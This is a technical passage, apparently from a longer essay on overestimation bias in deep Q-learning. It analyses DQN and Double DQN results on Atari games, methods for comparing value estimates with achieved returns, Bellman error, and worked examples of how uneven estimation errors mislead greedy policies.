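$$Q - Q_* = (Q - y) + (y - \hat{y}) + (\hat{y} - Q_*).$$

Here $Q_*$ is the optimal value, $y$ is the DQN target, and $\hat{y}$ is what the paper calls the true target. The first part is the difference between the network's estimate and the target it was trained on. The second is the overestimation in the target itself, and the third is the difference that would remain between the true target and the optimal value. A deterministic game doesn't make the first part zero, and this error can become overestimation in the next round of training, when the target takes the maximum over action values that contain it.

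*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) returned to Asterix because of DQN's record on that game. It used a simpler comparison, between each agent's highest value estimate at the opening screen and the discounted return the agent then collected. This avoids averaging over many different states, but it tests the estimates in only one state.

### Pong

According to van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN plays Pong optimally even though it slightly overestimates the value of its policy, so overestimation does not always harm play. The score tables give DQN 18.9 points and Double DQN 21.0, the highest possible score. This doesn't contradict the claim, because the DQN figure comes from the agent that Mnih and colleagues had trained, not from the new runs.

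In Pong, a small error in the estimated values is unlikely to do harm at the moments that decide a point. In the sequence that Mnih and colleagues plotted, the values of "up" and "down" were so far apart just before the ball arrived that an overestimate of a tenth of a point wouldn't have changed the agent's choice. A few moments earlier, the same error could easily have changed how the actions ranked, but the agent still had time to reach the ball.

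### Scores in 49 games

Raw scores in different games aren't comparable, so van Hasselt and colleagues converted each one to a scale on which random play is 0% and a professional human tester is 100%:

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}.$$

In the first test, each episode began with up to 30 idle moves and lasted up to five minutes of game time. The agent took a random action 5% of the time. In the second test, the agent took over from positions in a human's game. The tuned version of Double DQN appears only in the second test.

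| Normalized score over 49 games | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle-move starts, median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Idle-move starts, mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts, median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts, mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The medians are more informative than the means because a few games dominate the means. In Video Pinball, the human tester scored only about 1,000 points more than random play, so any large score becomes a very large percentage. DQN reached 2,539% and Double DQN 5,165%. This game accounts for 54 of the 89 percentage points by which Double DQN raised the mean with idle-move starts. With human starts, the human tester scored less than random play in Video Pinball. The formula would therefore turn a high score into a negative percentage, but the published table lists Double DQN's result as positive, at 2,670%.

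Some of the improvements were large. With idle-move starts, Double DQN raised the score from 233% to 617% in Road Runner, from 70% to 180% in Asterix and from 54% to 111% in Zaxxon. In Double Dunk, the rise from 17% to 397% was a gain of only about 12 points, because random play and human play are just 3.1 points apart in that game.

By raw score with idle-move starts, Double DQN did better than DQN in 30 games and worse in 18, and the two tied at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Several of the losses were small, such as 43% to 40% in Alien, but others were large. Centipede fell from 63% to 21%, Atlantis from 452% to 321% and Venture from 32% to 8%. If the two algorithms were equally good and each game were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would occur about one time in nine.

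The result is much clearer with human starts, where Double DQN did worse in only 8 of the 49 games. Coin tosses would produce a split that uneven about once in 500,000 tries. Only Chopper Command, Gravitar and Robotank were losses with both kinds of start. Double DQN beat DQN from human starts in the other 15 games it had lost with idle-move starts, so a loss in a single game and a single test is weak evidence about the algorithm.

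There are two reasons to be careful with the individual scores. First, the DQN scores in these tables come from earlier publications, not from the runs behind the value curves. The settings were the same, but different teams trained and tested the agents. Second, van Hasselt and colleagues tested each agent every million steps and kept the best version, as Mnih and colleagues had done. Machado and colleagues criticize this practice because it hides how stable the learning was. An agent that plays well halfway through training and then collapses, as DQN did in Asterix, keeps its score from before the collapse, so the tables can make DQN look better than it was at the end of training.

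The settings also favoured DQN, if anything, because Mnih and colleagues had chosen them for DQN and Double DQN used them unchanged in the main comparison. The tuned version of Double DQN refreshed its target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, which gave the two networks more time to differ. It also explored less, with 1% random actions at the end of training instead of 10%, and used one shared bias term for all the action values in the last layer. Each change helped, but nobody retuned DQN in the same way for this comparison, so the rise from 88.4% to 116.7% does not show how much of the gain came from lower overestimation and how much from less exploration.

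### What the human starts tested

An agent that always starts a deterministic game from the same position could do well by memorizing a sequence of moves. Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues introduced human starts to check for this in *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). For each game, they took 100 random positions from a professional player's play and let the agent continue from each. An episode could last up to 30 minutes, including the time the human took to reach the position, and only points the agent won counted.

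DQN did poorly from these positions. In seven of the 49 games, it scored lower than random play. The games discussed above show how much the results depend on the test:

| Game | Start | Random play | Human | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | idle moves | −20.7 | 9.3 | 18.9 | 21.0 | – |
| Pong | human | −18.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| Asterix | idle moves | 210 | 8,503 | 6,012 | 15,150 | – |
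| Asterix | human | 165 | 7,536 | 125 | 5,285 | 16,837 |
| Wizard of Wor | idle moves | 564 | 4,757 | 3,393 | 5,204 | – |
| Wizard of Wor | human | 804 | 4,556 | 246 | 155 | 6,201 |

Double DQN raised a score below random play to a respectable one in Asterix, but not in Wizard of Wor. Its value estimates in Wizard of Wor were far more stable than DQN's, and it beat the human tester when games began with idle moves, but it scored even lower than DQN from human starts. Stable estimates in the states an agent usually visits evidently do not guarantee good play elsewhere.

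More varied experience may help with that. Nair and colleagues built a distributed version of DQN called Gorila, which collected experience from 100 copies of the game in parallel. Gorila kept the ordinary DQN target, including the maximum, and scored 10,431 in Wizard of Wor from human starts, more than either version of Double DQN. They suggest that it generalizes better because it sees many more states. Gorila also differs from DQN in its optimizer and in several safeguards against bad updates, so the improvement can't be attributed to varied experience alone. But the result shows that an agent can keep the maximum in its target and still play well in a game where DQN failed.

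Van Hasselt and colleagues conclude from the human starts that Double DQN is more robust and doesn't seem to exploit the determinism of the games. Its median score fell from 114.7% to 88.4% between the two tests, while DQN's halved. But the tests also differ in their time limits and in the human and random scores used to scale the results, so the starting position may not explain the whole drop. Machado and colleagues also object that the game is still deterministic after the agent takes over, and that memorizing methods like the Brute still perform well under this kind of test.

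The human starts have a more basic limit as evidence about overestimation, because they measured scores and not value estimates. One would expect a network's estimates to be least reliable in unfamiliar positions, but the published results don't include the agents' estimates for those positions.

### Games with random action repeats

Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* to make the games themselves unpredictable. At each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of using its new one. The agent can't know exactly when a move will take effect, so replaying a memorized sequence no longer works.

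They trained and tested three algorithms on five games with and without sticky actions. The results for two of them were:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

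The Brute's scores fell sharply, while DQN's hardly changed. This suggests that DQN had been learning to respond to the screen all along, at least in these five games, and that its value estimates in the deterministic games didn't come from memorized sequences.

Sticky actions also bring back the randomness that the 2015 study had excluded. The same action in the same state can now lead to different rewards and next states. As the roulette example showed, this randomness is itself a cause of overestimation, so the bias should persist. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that with sticky actions even Double DQN overestimated its returns in 56 of 57 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge. Plain DQN would probably fare no better, since its target is at least as high for the same pair of networks. It is harder to say how much of the bias in these games comes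 from the random repeats, because Machado and colleagues compared scores with and without them but did not compare value estimates.

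## How to measure the gap between predicted and achieved return

An estimated value is a forecast for one state, one action and one policy, and a fair test has to match all three. Write $G_\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted return that policy π collects after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The bias of an estimate is then

$$\text{bias}(s,a) = Q(s,a) - G_\pi(s,a),$$

and the average bias is the mean of this difference over a stated set of states and actions.

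If neither the game nor the policy involves chance, one episode gives the exact return from every state it passes through. The return at each step is the reward at that step plus γ times the return from the next, so we can calculate the returns by working backwards from the end. With γ = 0.99, an episode that ends with rewards of 0, 0 and 1 has returns of 0.9801, 0.99 and 1 at its last three steps. If the game or the policy does involve chance, each return is only a sample, and we need many samples to estimate the expected return.

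### Taking the 2015 protocol apart

The value curves that van Hasselt and colleagues plotted for DQN and Double DQN show the average

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a Q(S_t, a),$$

where $T$ is 125,000 steps of play. Their printed formula has argmax in place of max, which must be a slip. Argmax gives the action with the highest value, not the value itself, so the printed version would average the numbers that label the joystick moves.

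The horizontal line for the achieved return comes from the best saved version of the agent, which may not be the network that made the predictions on the curve. Suppose the final network predicts 6 on average but earns only 2 because its play has deteriorated, while the best saved version earned 5. The plot shows a gap of 1, although the final network overestimates its own policy by 4. Early in training, an overestimate can look like an underestimate. A network that predicts 3 and earns 1 overestimates by 2, but its curve lies 2 below the line. Only the right-hand end of such a plot is much use for judging bias, and in a game like Asterix, where DQN's play collapsed, the gap there is probably smaller than the true bias.

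(Picking the best of 50 saved versions by score is also a small case of the optimizer's curse. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the return in new episodes after training, so a lucky score at selection doesn't raise the line.)

The two averages also cover different states, so they can differ even when every estimate is correct. Suppose states in a game's first level are worth 8 and those in its second level are worth 2, whichever version of the network is playing. If the final network estimates these values correctly and spends 90% of its steps in the first level, its average estimate is 7.4. If the best version spends half its steps in each level, its average return is 5. The plot would then show an overestimate of 2.4.

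### Comparing each estimate with its own return

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing estimates and returns from the same network and the same moments of play. After every 250,000 steps of training, the current network plays for 125,000 steps. For each state and action in the completed episodes, they calculate the difference between the network's estimate for that action and the discounted return that followed, then average these differences.

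Q-learning estimates the return of greedy play, so random actions during the test change the return that the estimates are compared with. Van Hasselt and colleagues used 5% random actions in their score tests. At that rate, an agent has a 99.4% chance of taking at least one random action in 100 steps. If a single wrong move can lose a life, correct estimates for greedy play will look too high. Nagarajan and colleagues used 0.1%, which reduces the chance to 9.5%.

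The evaluated agents took occasional random actions because a fully greedy agent can get stuck. In Breakout, the agent has to press "fire" to launch the ball after losing a life. If the greedy action is anything else, the agent never launches the ball and earns nothing more. Random actions can therefore raise the return as well as lower it, so a correction for them can't assume that they always lower it.

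The achieved return also needs to be computed from rewards clipped as they were in training. For example, an enemy worth 200 points that the agent shoots ten steps later adds 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90 to the clipped return and 181 to the raw one. Compared with raw returns, even a badly inflated estimate of 5 would look far too low.

Time limits have only a small effect on the measured return. Nagarajan and colleagues cut episodes off after 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps. If a tester counted the cutoff as the end of the game, the returns for steps near it would be too low, but at γ = 0.99 this error shrinks quickly for earlier steps. For an agent that earns reward at a steady rate, the average return would be only 0.4% too low, or 2.2% with the five-minute limit of the 2015 score tests.

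Nagarajan and colleagues instead fill in the missing part of the return with the network's own estimate for the last state. The measured return then depends partly on the estimates being tested, so an inflated estimate for the last state hides some of the bias. The effect is small, because the filled-in value has a weight below 0.005 for more than 98% of the steps in an episode that reaches the limit. In 37 of their 57 games, no test episode reached it.

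The average return also excludes the episode still in progress when the 125,000 steps run out. An agent that always survives to the limit completes four episodes, and the other 17,000 steps don't count. Long episodes are more likely to be left unfinished, so in games where episode lengths vary a lot, the average is slightly biased towards short ones.

### The spread of the bias

An average bias of zero can hide large errors that cancel. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, therefore reported the standard deviation of the bias as well as its mean. Their agents control simulated bodies, such as a four-legged one called Ant, and an action is a set of continuous numbers instead of a joystick move. They ran episodes with the current policy from different random starting states and compared the estimate with the achieved return for every state and action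 visited. Returns change a great deal during training, so they divided each difference by the size of the average return:

$$\text{normalized bias}(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)}{\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar s, \bar a \sim \pi}\left[Q^\pi(\bar s, \bar a)\right]\right|}.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true value under the current policy π, and the expectation is over the states and actions that this policy visits.

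Their reason for adding the standard deviation was that a uniform error doesn't change which action has the highest estimate. A nearly uniform bias can then be preferable to a very uneven one with a small mean. Two imaginary networks, tested in the same four states, show how far the measures can disagree:

| Errors in the four states | Average bias | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
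| +5, +5, +5, +5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| +6, −6, +4, −4 | 0 | 5.1 | 5 |

Suppose one network's estimates are always 5 too high and another's have errors of +6, −6, +4 and −4. The two are about equally inaccurate. Mean squared error, which is the square of the average bias plus the square of the standard deviation, is 25 for the first network and 26 for the second. If the average return is 50, the first has a normalized average bias of 0.10 and a normalized standard deviation of 0. These figures are reversed for the second, so it would look perfect if judged by average bias alone.

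Chen and colleagues compared three algorithms that all made 20 updates per step of experience. Their own, REDQ, keeps ten value networks and uses the lower estimate from a random pair of them in each target. AVG also keeps several networks but uses their average. SAC-20 is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that normally makes one update per step.

In Ant, REDQ learned much faster than SAC-20 and AVG. Its bias had a very low standard deviation for most of training, and the mean was slightly and almost constantly negative. SAC-20's bias had a fluctuating mean and a high standard deviation. AVG's average bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's, but its standard deviation was consistently higher. Ranking the algorithms by average bias alone would therefore have put AVG ahead of REDQ, even though REDQ learned faster.

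I would not read too much into the size of these differences, because normalizing lowers the figure more for agents that earn higher returns. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 give a normalized figure of 0.5 when the average return is 10, but 0.1 when it is 50. REDQ earned higher returns, so its figure would have been lower even with the same raw errors. Chance also adds to the figure, because the agents choose their actions partly at random and each comparison uses a single return. If every estimate were exactly 5 above the expected return, and individual returns varied around that expectation with a standard deviation of 3, the measured standard deviation of the bias would be 3 instead of 0.

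A comparison within REDQ is better controlled. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of networks in steps from 2 to 15, the standard deviation generally fell and performance in Ant improved. But a variant that averages over all pairs of networks, instead of drawing one pair at random, had a mean and standard deviation similar to REDQ's and still did much worse in Ant. Learning is evidently also affected by something that these two measures don't capture.

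### Actions the policy doesn't take

Comparing predicted and achieved return measures error only for the actions the agent took, because the other actions have no achieved return. But the agent's choice depends on its estimates for all the actions.

Suppose that in each of four states an agent estimates "left" at 10 and "right" at 9. It goes left every time and earns 5, so the measured bias is +5 in all four states, with a standard deviation of 0. Even an error this uniform can be harmful. If going right would have earned 8, the agent made the wrong choice in every state, because it overestimated left by 5 and right by only 1. The test doesn't show this because it measures the error only for the action the agent took.

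The standard deviation can also be large when the agent picks the right actions. If the estimates for both actions are 6 too high in one state and 6 too low in another, the agent still picks the better action in each. Only errors that differ between the actions in a state can change which one it picks, and a test with one action per state can't distinguish these from errors that differ only between states.

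A deterministic emulator allows a more direct test. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari test bed, describes commands that save and restore the complete state of the emulator, including its memory and registers. A tester can save a position, take one action, let the agent play greedily from there and record the clipped, discounted return. Restoring the position and repeating this with every other action gives the true value of each action under the agent's greedy policy. (The tester must save the last four frames too, because they are the network's input.)

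The measurement takes little time. With γ = 0.99, all rewards more than 1,000 steps away add less than 0.005 to a return, so the tester can stop each run there. Testing 18 actions from one position then takes 18,000 steps, or 72,000 frames. At the 2012 emulator's top speed of 6,000 frames per second, one position would take 12 seconds and 500 positions 100 minutes, plus the time the network needs to choose actions.

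The tester can then count how often the action with the highest estimate also has the highest return. The tester should also record how much return each wrong choice loses, because a wrong choice between two nearly equal actions loses almost none.

This test changes one action and leaves the rest of the policy the same, so a good action can look bad if the agent plays badly afterwards. In the three-state chain described earlier, an agent that quits in C earns 0.81 by advancing in A and 1 by quitting in A, although advancing is worth 8.1 with optimal play. The agent of Mnih and colleagues receives only screen images, so two saved positions can look identical to it, as in the countdown example. If their best actions differ, the agent can't rank the actions correctly in both.

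### Ranking checks outside Atari

*VinePPO* (2024) reports a check of this kind for a language model that solves mathematics problems in steps. During training, a value network estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. To find the true chance for a given partial solution, the researchers had the model complete it 256 times. They then sampled five next steps from the same partial solution and tested whether the network gave the best one the highest value.

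For most of training, the network did little better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time. Yet its explained variance, a standard measure of how much of the variation in returns its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, high enough to suggest that it was well trained. A network could achieve that by separating easy problems from hard ones, without being able to identify which next step is better.

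Each true value is estimated from 256 completions and has a standard error of up to 0.03, so where steps were nearly tied, the wrong one may sometimes have been labelled "best". That can't be the main explanation, because estimates from small samples of completions (nine by default) identified the best step with high accuracy. Maximization bias isn't the explanation either, because PPO, the training algorithm, estimates the value of the current policy without taking a maximum over actions.

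Such checks are harder when the outcome depends on chance. *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) tried to estimate the value of each action taken by an agent that repairs computer networks. It compared the agent's success rates when resumed from the states before and after the action, four times from each state. For 75 of 102 actions, the estimated difference was exactly zero. With four attempts, a success rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so many small differences won't show up.

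The spacing of the test points also limits what one can conclude. *TPPO* (2026) uses sampled continuations to estimate values at fixed points along a language model's response, and notes that the change between two points doesn't determine the sign of every smaller change between them. In a deterministic game with a greedy agent, one continuation gives the exact return for an action, and the tester can run one for each action at every step.

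### Values that no policy could reach

Some errors are large enough to detect without playing any episodes, because no true value can exceed 100 with clipped rewards and γ = 0.99. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) used this limit to monitor many variants of DQN on 57 games. They tracked each network's largest absolute action value, and used the term *soft divergence* for cases where it exceeded 100 but did not grow forever.

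An estimate above the ceiling is certainly wrong, whether it is meant to predict the agent's return or the optimal value. But realistic values are usually much smaller than 100, so an estimate can be far too high and still fall below the ceiling, as when a network predicts 90 where the agent earns 2.

Knowledge of the game can tighten the limit. If an agent can score at most once every 50 steps, the upper limit is 1/(1 − 0.99⁵⁰), or about 2.5. If a game never takes points away, no true value is below 0.

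The timing of the measurement also matters. In the 2018 experiments, estimates frequently spiked above a million and then typically fell back below 100, so a check at the end of training would have missed the spikes.

### Why a small Bellman error is not enough

The *Bellman error* can also be computed without test episodes. It is an estimate minus the sum of the reward and γ times the estimate for the next state and the action that the policy takes there. DQN's training reduces a similar quantity, in which the next-state estimate comes from the target network. A small Bellman error is not a reliable sign of accurate values, even though correct values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) explain why.

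Let Δ be the *value error*, the estimate minus the true value under the policy. True values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel, and in a deterministic environment only the errors remain:

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\Delta(s',a').$$

Two sets of value estimates can have the same average Bellman error even when one is a hundred times less accurate. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1 everywhere. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the size of the Bellman error is 0.01 or 1.99 equally often, which also averages 1. With this γ, the average size of the value error over the states and actions that the policy visits can be anything from about 0.5 to 100 times that of the Bellman error.

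Fujimoto and colleagues study fixed policies, but the formula also applies to the greedy policy of a Q-network, because the highest estimate in the next state is the estimate for the greedy action. Bootstrapping produces the kind of errors that cancel. In the chain, an estimate of 12 instead of 10 in C led to estimates of 10.8 in B and 9.72 in A. The Bellman error is 2 in C and zero in A and B, although all three values are too high.

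If the data contained no steps from C, the Bellman error would be zero throughout the data. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that when the data lack a step the policy would eventually take, infinitely many wrong sets of values fit the remaining steps perfectly.

They then trained networks to evaluate expert policies in five deterministic control tasks. One method, Bellman residual minimization, reduces the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, takes next-state estimates from a frozen copy of the network, as DQN does. These are the results for Humanoid, a simulated human body. In the noisy data, half of the actions were random and the rest had random noise added.

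| Source of the data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error, relative to average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert policy | Residual minimization | 1.11 | 6% |
| The expert policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noisy version | Residual minimization | 0.07 | 63% |
| Noisy version | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 10% |

The method with the smaller Bellman error had the larger value error on both sets of data. Residual minimization had a smaller Bellman error on the noisy data than on the expert data, but its value error was ten times as large on the noisy data.

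Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error when they looked at one algorithm at a time and used data from the policy under evaluation. DQN's replay memory doesn't meet the second condition, because it holds records from many older policies. Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the loss using a frozen copy of the network was no more closely related to the value error than the Bellman error was.

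## Why uneven errors can mislead a policy whose average bias is small

An agent that overestimates every action by the same amount still chooses correctly, because adding 5 to every estimate doesn't change their ranking. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore would not expect uniformly high values to make a policy worse. They are concerned about overestimates that differ between states and actions, because bootstrapping then spreads wrong information about which states are better than others. This can harm the policy even if the estimates are right on average.

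The argument has four premises:

1. A greedy choice depends only on the differences between the action values in one state.
2. Bootstrapping turns errors that differ between next states into errors that differ between actions.
3. Overestimation does differ between states.
4. An average over many states and actions doesn't reveal these differences.

The argument's points about greedy choices and averages are simple arithmetic, and its point about bootstrapping follows from the formula for the target. But we need evidence that overestimation differs between states and, though the list leaves this out, that the differences are large enough to change the agent's choices.

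### From the next state to the present choice

Suppose an action in a deterministic game brings a reward $r$ and leads to a state $s'$ whose true value is $V(s')$. If the highest estimate in $s'$ is too high by $E(s')$, the target is $r + \gamma V(s') + \gamma E(s')$. Once the agent's estimate reaches this target, the action is overvalued by $\gamma E(s')$. For two actions that lead to states $s_1$ and $s_2$, the errors then differ by

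$$\gamma\,\big(E(s_1) - E(s_2)\big).$$

The agent picks a worse action if the estimation errors favour the second-best action over the best one by more than the *action gap*, which is the difference between the two actions' true values.

An error that is the same for every action in a state can therefore still mislead the policy if it differs between states. In an earlier example, the estimates are 6 too high for both actions in one state and 6 too low for both in another, which doesn't change the choice in either state. But with γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the first state will soon look 5.4 too good, and an action that leads to the second will look 5.4 too bad. If an earlier state offers both of these actions, the agent could prefer the first even if it is up to 10.8 worse.

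| Pattern of error | Greedy choice now | Greedy choice after further updates |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all states and actions | Correct | Correct if no action ends the episode |
| Same for all actions in a state, but different between states | Correct | Can be wrong |
| Different between actions in a state | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |

### An example in which the worse action wins

An agent can choose between two actions, neither of which brings an immediate reward. One leads to a state with 10 actions that are each worth 1.0, and the other leads to a state with 2 actions that are each worth 1.1. The discount factor is 0.9, so the true values of the two actions are 0.90 and 0.99. The agent's estimates in both next states have independent errors, equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. By Thrun and Schwartz's formula, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average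 of 0.245 with 10 actions and 0.10 with 2.

| | Action leading to 10 choices | Action leading to 2 choices |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Expected target | 0.9 × 1.245 = 1.12 | 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08 |
| Bias | 0.22 | 0.09 |

If the errors are redrawn each time and the agent averages many targets, it will settle on the worse action. Even with a single target for each action, it ranks the two wrongly 56% of the time.

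Now suppose that both next states have 10 actions, still worth 1.0 each in one state and 1.1 each in the other. The expected targets are 1.12 and 1.21, so the agent prefers the better action even though the average bias has risen from 0.16 to 0.22. A single pair of targets is in the wrong order only 7% of the time.

Uneven errors can mislead a policy even when the average bias is zero. If we subtract the average bias of the original example from both targets, they become 0.97 and 0.92. The first is now 0.07 too high and the second 0.07 too low, so the agent still picks the worse action. Lowering all estimates by the same amount therefore can't repair the policy.

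### Why overestimation differs between states

In the example, the errors differed because the number of tied actions differed. There is good evidence for this effect in simple problems. Döring and colleagues also give a lower bound on overestimation when a fixed total of $n$ episodes is divided among $k$ actions with random rewards. The bound is of order $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$, which is about four times as large for 10 actions as for 2, partly because the agent tries each action less often. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) compared several algorithms on problems where the agent makes a single choice among many options. The established methods' estimates moved further from the true value as the number of options grew. Double Q-learning's estimates were too low, and most of the others were too high. Replacing overestimation with underestimation therefore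 doesn't make the errors uniform.

An Atari game offers the same actions in every state, but the number of actions with nearly equal values varies. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of the racing game Enduro, where steering left or right matters only when a collision is near. If estimation errors are the same size in every state, they will inflate the maximum estimated value more on an empty road than just before a crash, when one action is clearly best. An agent could then overvalue states simply because its choice of action there makes little difference.

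Estimation errors also depend on how densely the states are sampled. In the polynomial experiment of van Hasselt and colleagues, the errors were larger near the left end of the range, where the plotted action had fewer sampled states. A network trained on a replay memory probably has similarly uneven errors, because the agent visits some parts of a game far more often than others.

### When an episode can end

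Even an error that starts out the same everywhere can become uneven. Suppose an agent can stop, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or continue to a state worth 1. With γ = 0.9, continuing is truly worth 0.9. If all the agent's estimates are 0.5 too high, it values stopping at 1.5 and continuing at 1.4, and correctly stops.

One update of each action reverses the ranking. The target for stopping is just the reward of 1, because there is no next state. The target for continuing is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The updates have removed all of the error from the value of stopping but only a tenth of it from the value of continuing.

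This mistake may not last long, since later updates can also correct the estimate for the next state, but it persists if the targets keep acquiring new bias. *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-Learning* (2025) points out that a constant bias $b$ in the target has the same effect on the final estimates as adding $b$ to the reward at every step. An action that ends the episode gets no such bonus, because its target has no maximum over next actions, so the bias favors actions that keep the episode going. With γ = 0.99 and a bias of only 0.01 per step, the estimated value of surviving forever without scoring is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same as an immediate reward of 1.

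### Errors in states the policy doesn't visit

Comparing estimates with achieved returns doesn't reveal errors in the estimates for actions the agent doesn't take, and those errors can determine the policy. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct a small deterministic example in which the policy makes only one choice. The estimates are exactly right in every state it visits after that choice, but the policy is still the worst possible one.

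The agent starts in state A, where it can go left or right. Going left takes it through B and D, with rewards of 1 then −1, for a total of 0. Going right takes it through C and E, with rewards of −1 then 3, for a total of 2. Rewards are not discounted, so the true values are 0 in B, −1 in D, 2 in C and 3 in E, and the agent should go right.

The agent, however, can store only one number for both B and E, and another for both C and D. It repeatedly fits these numbers to the states its current policy visits, then chooses the direction whose next state has the higher estimate.

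| Current policy | Estimate for B and E | Estimate for C and D | Greedy choice in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 | Left |
| Right | 3 | 2 | Left |

The agent ends up going left whichever policy it starts with. Its estimates for B and D are then perfect, so their average bias and the spread of their bias are both zero. The estimate for C is 3 too low, but the agent never visits C. In another version, where the left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, the agent switches between left and right forever.

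The failure doesn't require bootstrapping or a maximum in the target, so it isn't a case of maximization bias. Young and Sutton report that the same kind of failure can occur with bootstrapping and with neural networks.

### Long paths to a single reward

Thrun and Schwartz worked out in 1993 how much overestimation Q-learning can tolerate in a deterministic task where the only reward is 1, given at the goal. Along the best path, the values should rise as the agent gets closer to the goal. If a state further from the goal has a higher estimate than a nearer one, the agent may prefer to stay further away.

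They first assume that every maximum along the path is too high by $c$, where $c = \varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$, the average excess for $n$ tied actions. The value one step before the last action is then γ(1 + c) instead of γ. It must not exceed the last action's value of 1, so they expect learning to fail if

$$\gamma > \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With five actions and errors of up to 0.1 either way, $c$ is 0.067 and the limit is 0.9375. At the Atari agents' discount factor of 0.99, $c$ would have to stay below about 0.01. If $c$ were 0.02, the estimates far from the goal would approach 0.02 × 99 = 1.98, nearly twice the value of reaching the goal.

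They then consider a path of $L$ steps on which every estimate is correct except the one furthest from the goal. Its target is too high by γc, and it has to stay below its neighbour's value. The two correct values are $\gamma^L$ and $\gamma^{L-1}$, so learning is expected to fail if

$$\gamma^{L-1} - \gamma^L < \gamma c.$$

On a long path this difference is tiny. A discount factor well below 1 makes all distant values almost zero, and one very close to 1 makes neighbouring values almost equal. The difference is largest, relative to the error, when γ = (L − 2)/(L − 1). Using that most favourable value gives an upper limit on ε for any discount factor:

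| Number of actions | 10 steps | 60 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.130 | 0.0189 | 0.0112 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.0094 | 0.0056 | 0.0006 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.0070 | 0.0041 | 0.0004 |

For 60 steps and five actions, ε must be below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

Thrun and Schwartz remark that, surprisingly, the worst case is when every value but one is learned correctly. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, ε = 0.02 and γ = 58/59 (about 0.983), overestimation at every step gives an average bias of about 0.29. The values still rise all the way to the goal, because neighbouring states have similar errors. If only the estimate for the start, the state farthest from the goal, is wrong, the average bias is about 0.0002. But that estimate is higher than those of the next two states on the path, so an agent that can step back to the start would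 prefer this to moving forward.

These conditions describe when to expect failure in a deliberately difficult setting, with tied actions and a single reward. They don't rule out a discount factor of 0.99 in general, since DQN learned to play many Atari games with it. Those games often give rewards more frequently, and a few decisive actions can stand out from the rest.

Thrun and Schwartz tested the predicted limit on the discount factor with their simulated robot. They trained it for 300 episodes with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.98 and measured how often it reached the goal from 20 test positions, averaging over eight runs. Their best approximator stored individual examples and fitted local polynomials to them. It learned well with many of the lower discount factors but failed completely at 0.98. A standard network with sigmoid units performed nearly as well overall, while networks made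 entirely of sinusoidal or radial basis units never did better than choosing actions at random.

The failure at a discount factor of 0.98 fits the theory but doesn't isolate overestimation as the cause. A higher discount factor also brings neighbouring values closer together and lets old errors persist longer, so learning could have failed within 300 episodes even with an unbiased target. Thrun and Schwartz found large overestimates in the less successful cases, which supports their explanation, but they didn't run the same approximators with a different target, as the later comparison of DQN and Double DQN did.

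### A limit on the loss

How bad can a greedy policy be if its estimates are wrong by a known amount? Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if every estimate is within ε of the optimal action value, the return from any state falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

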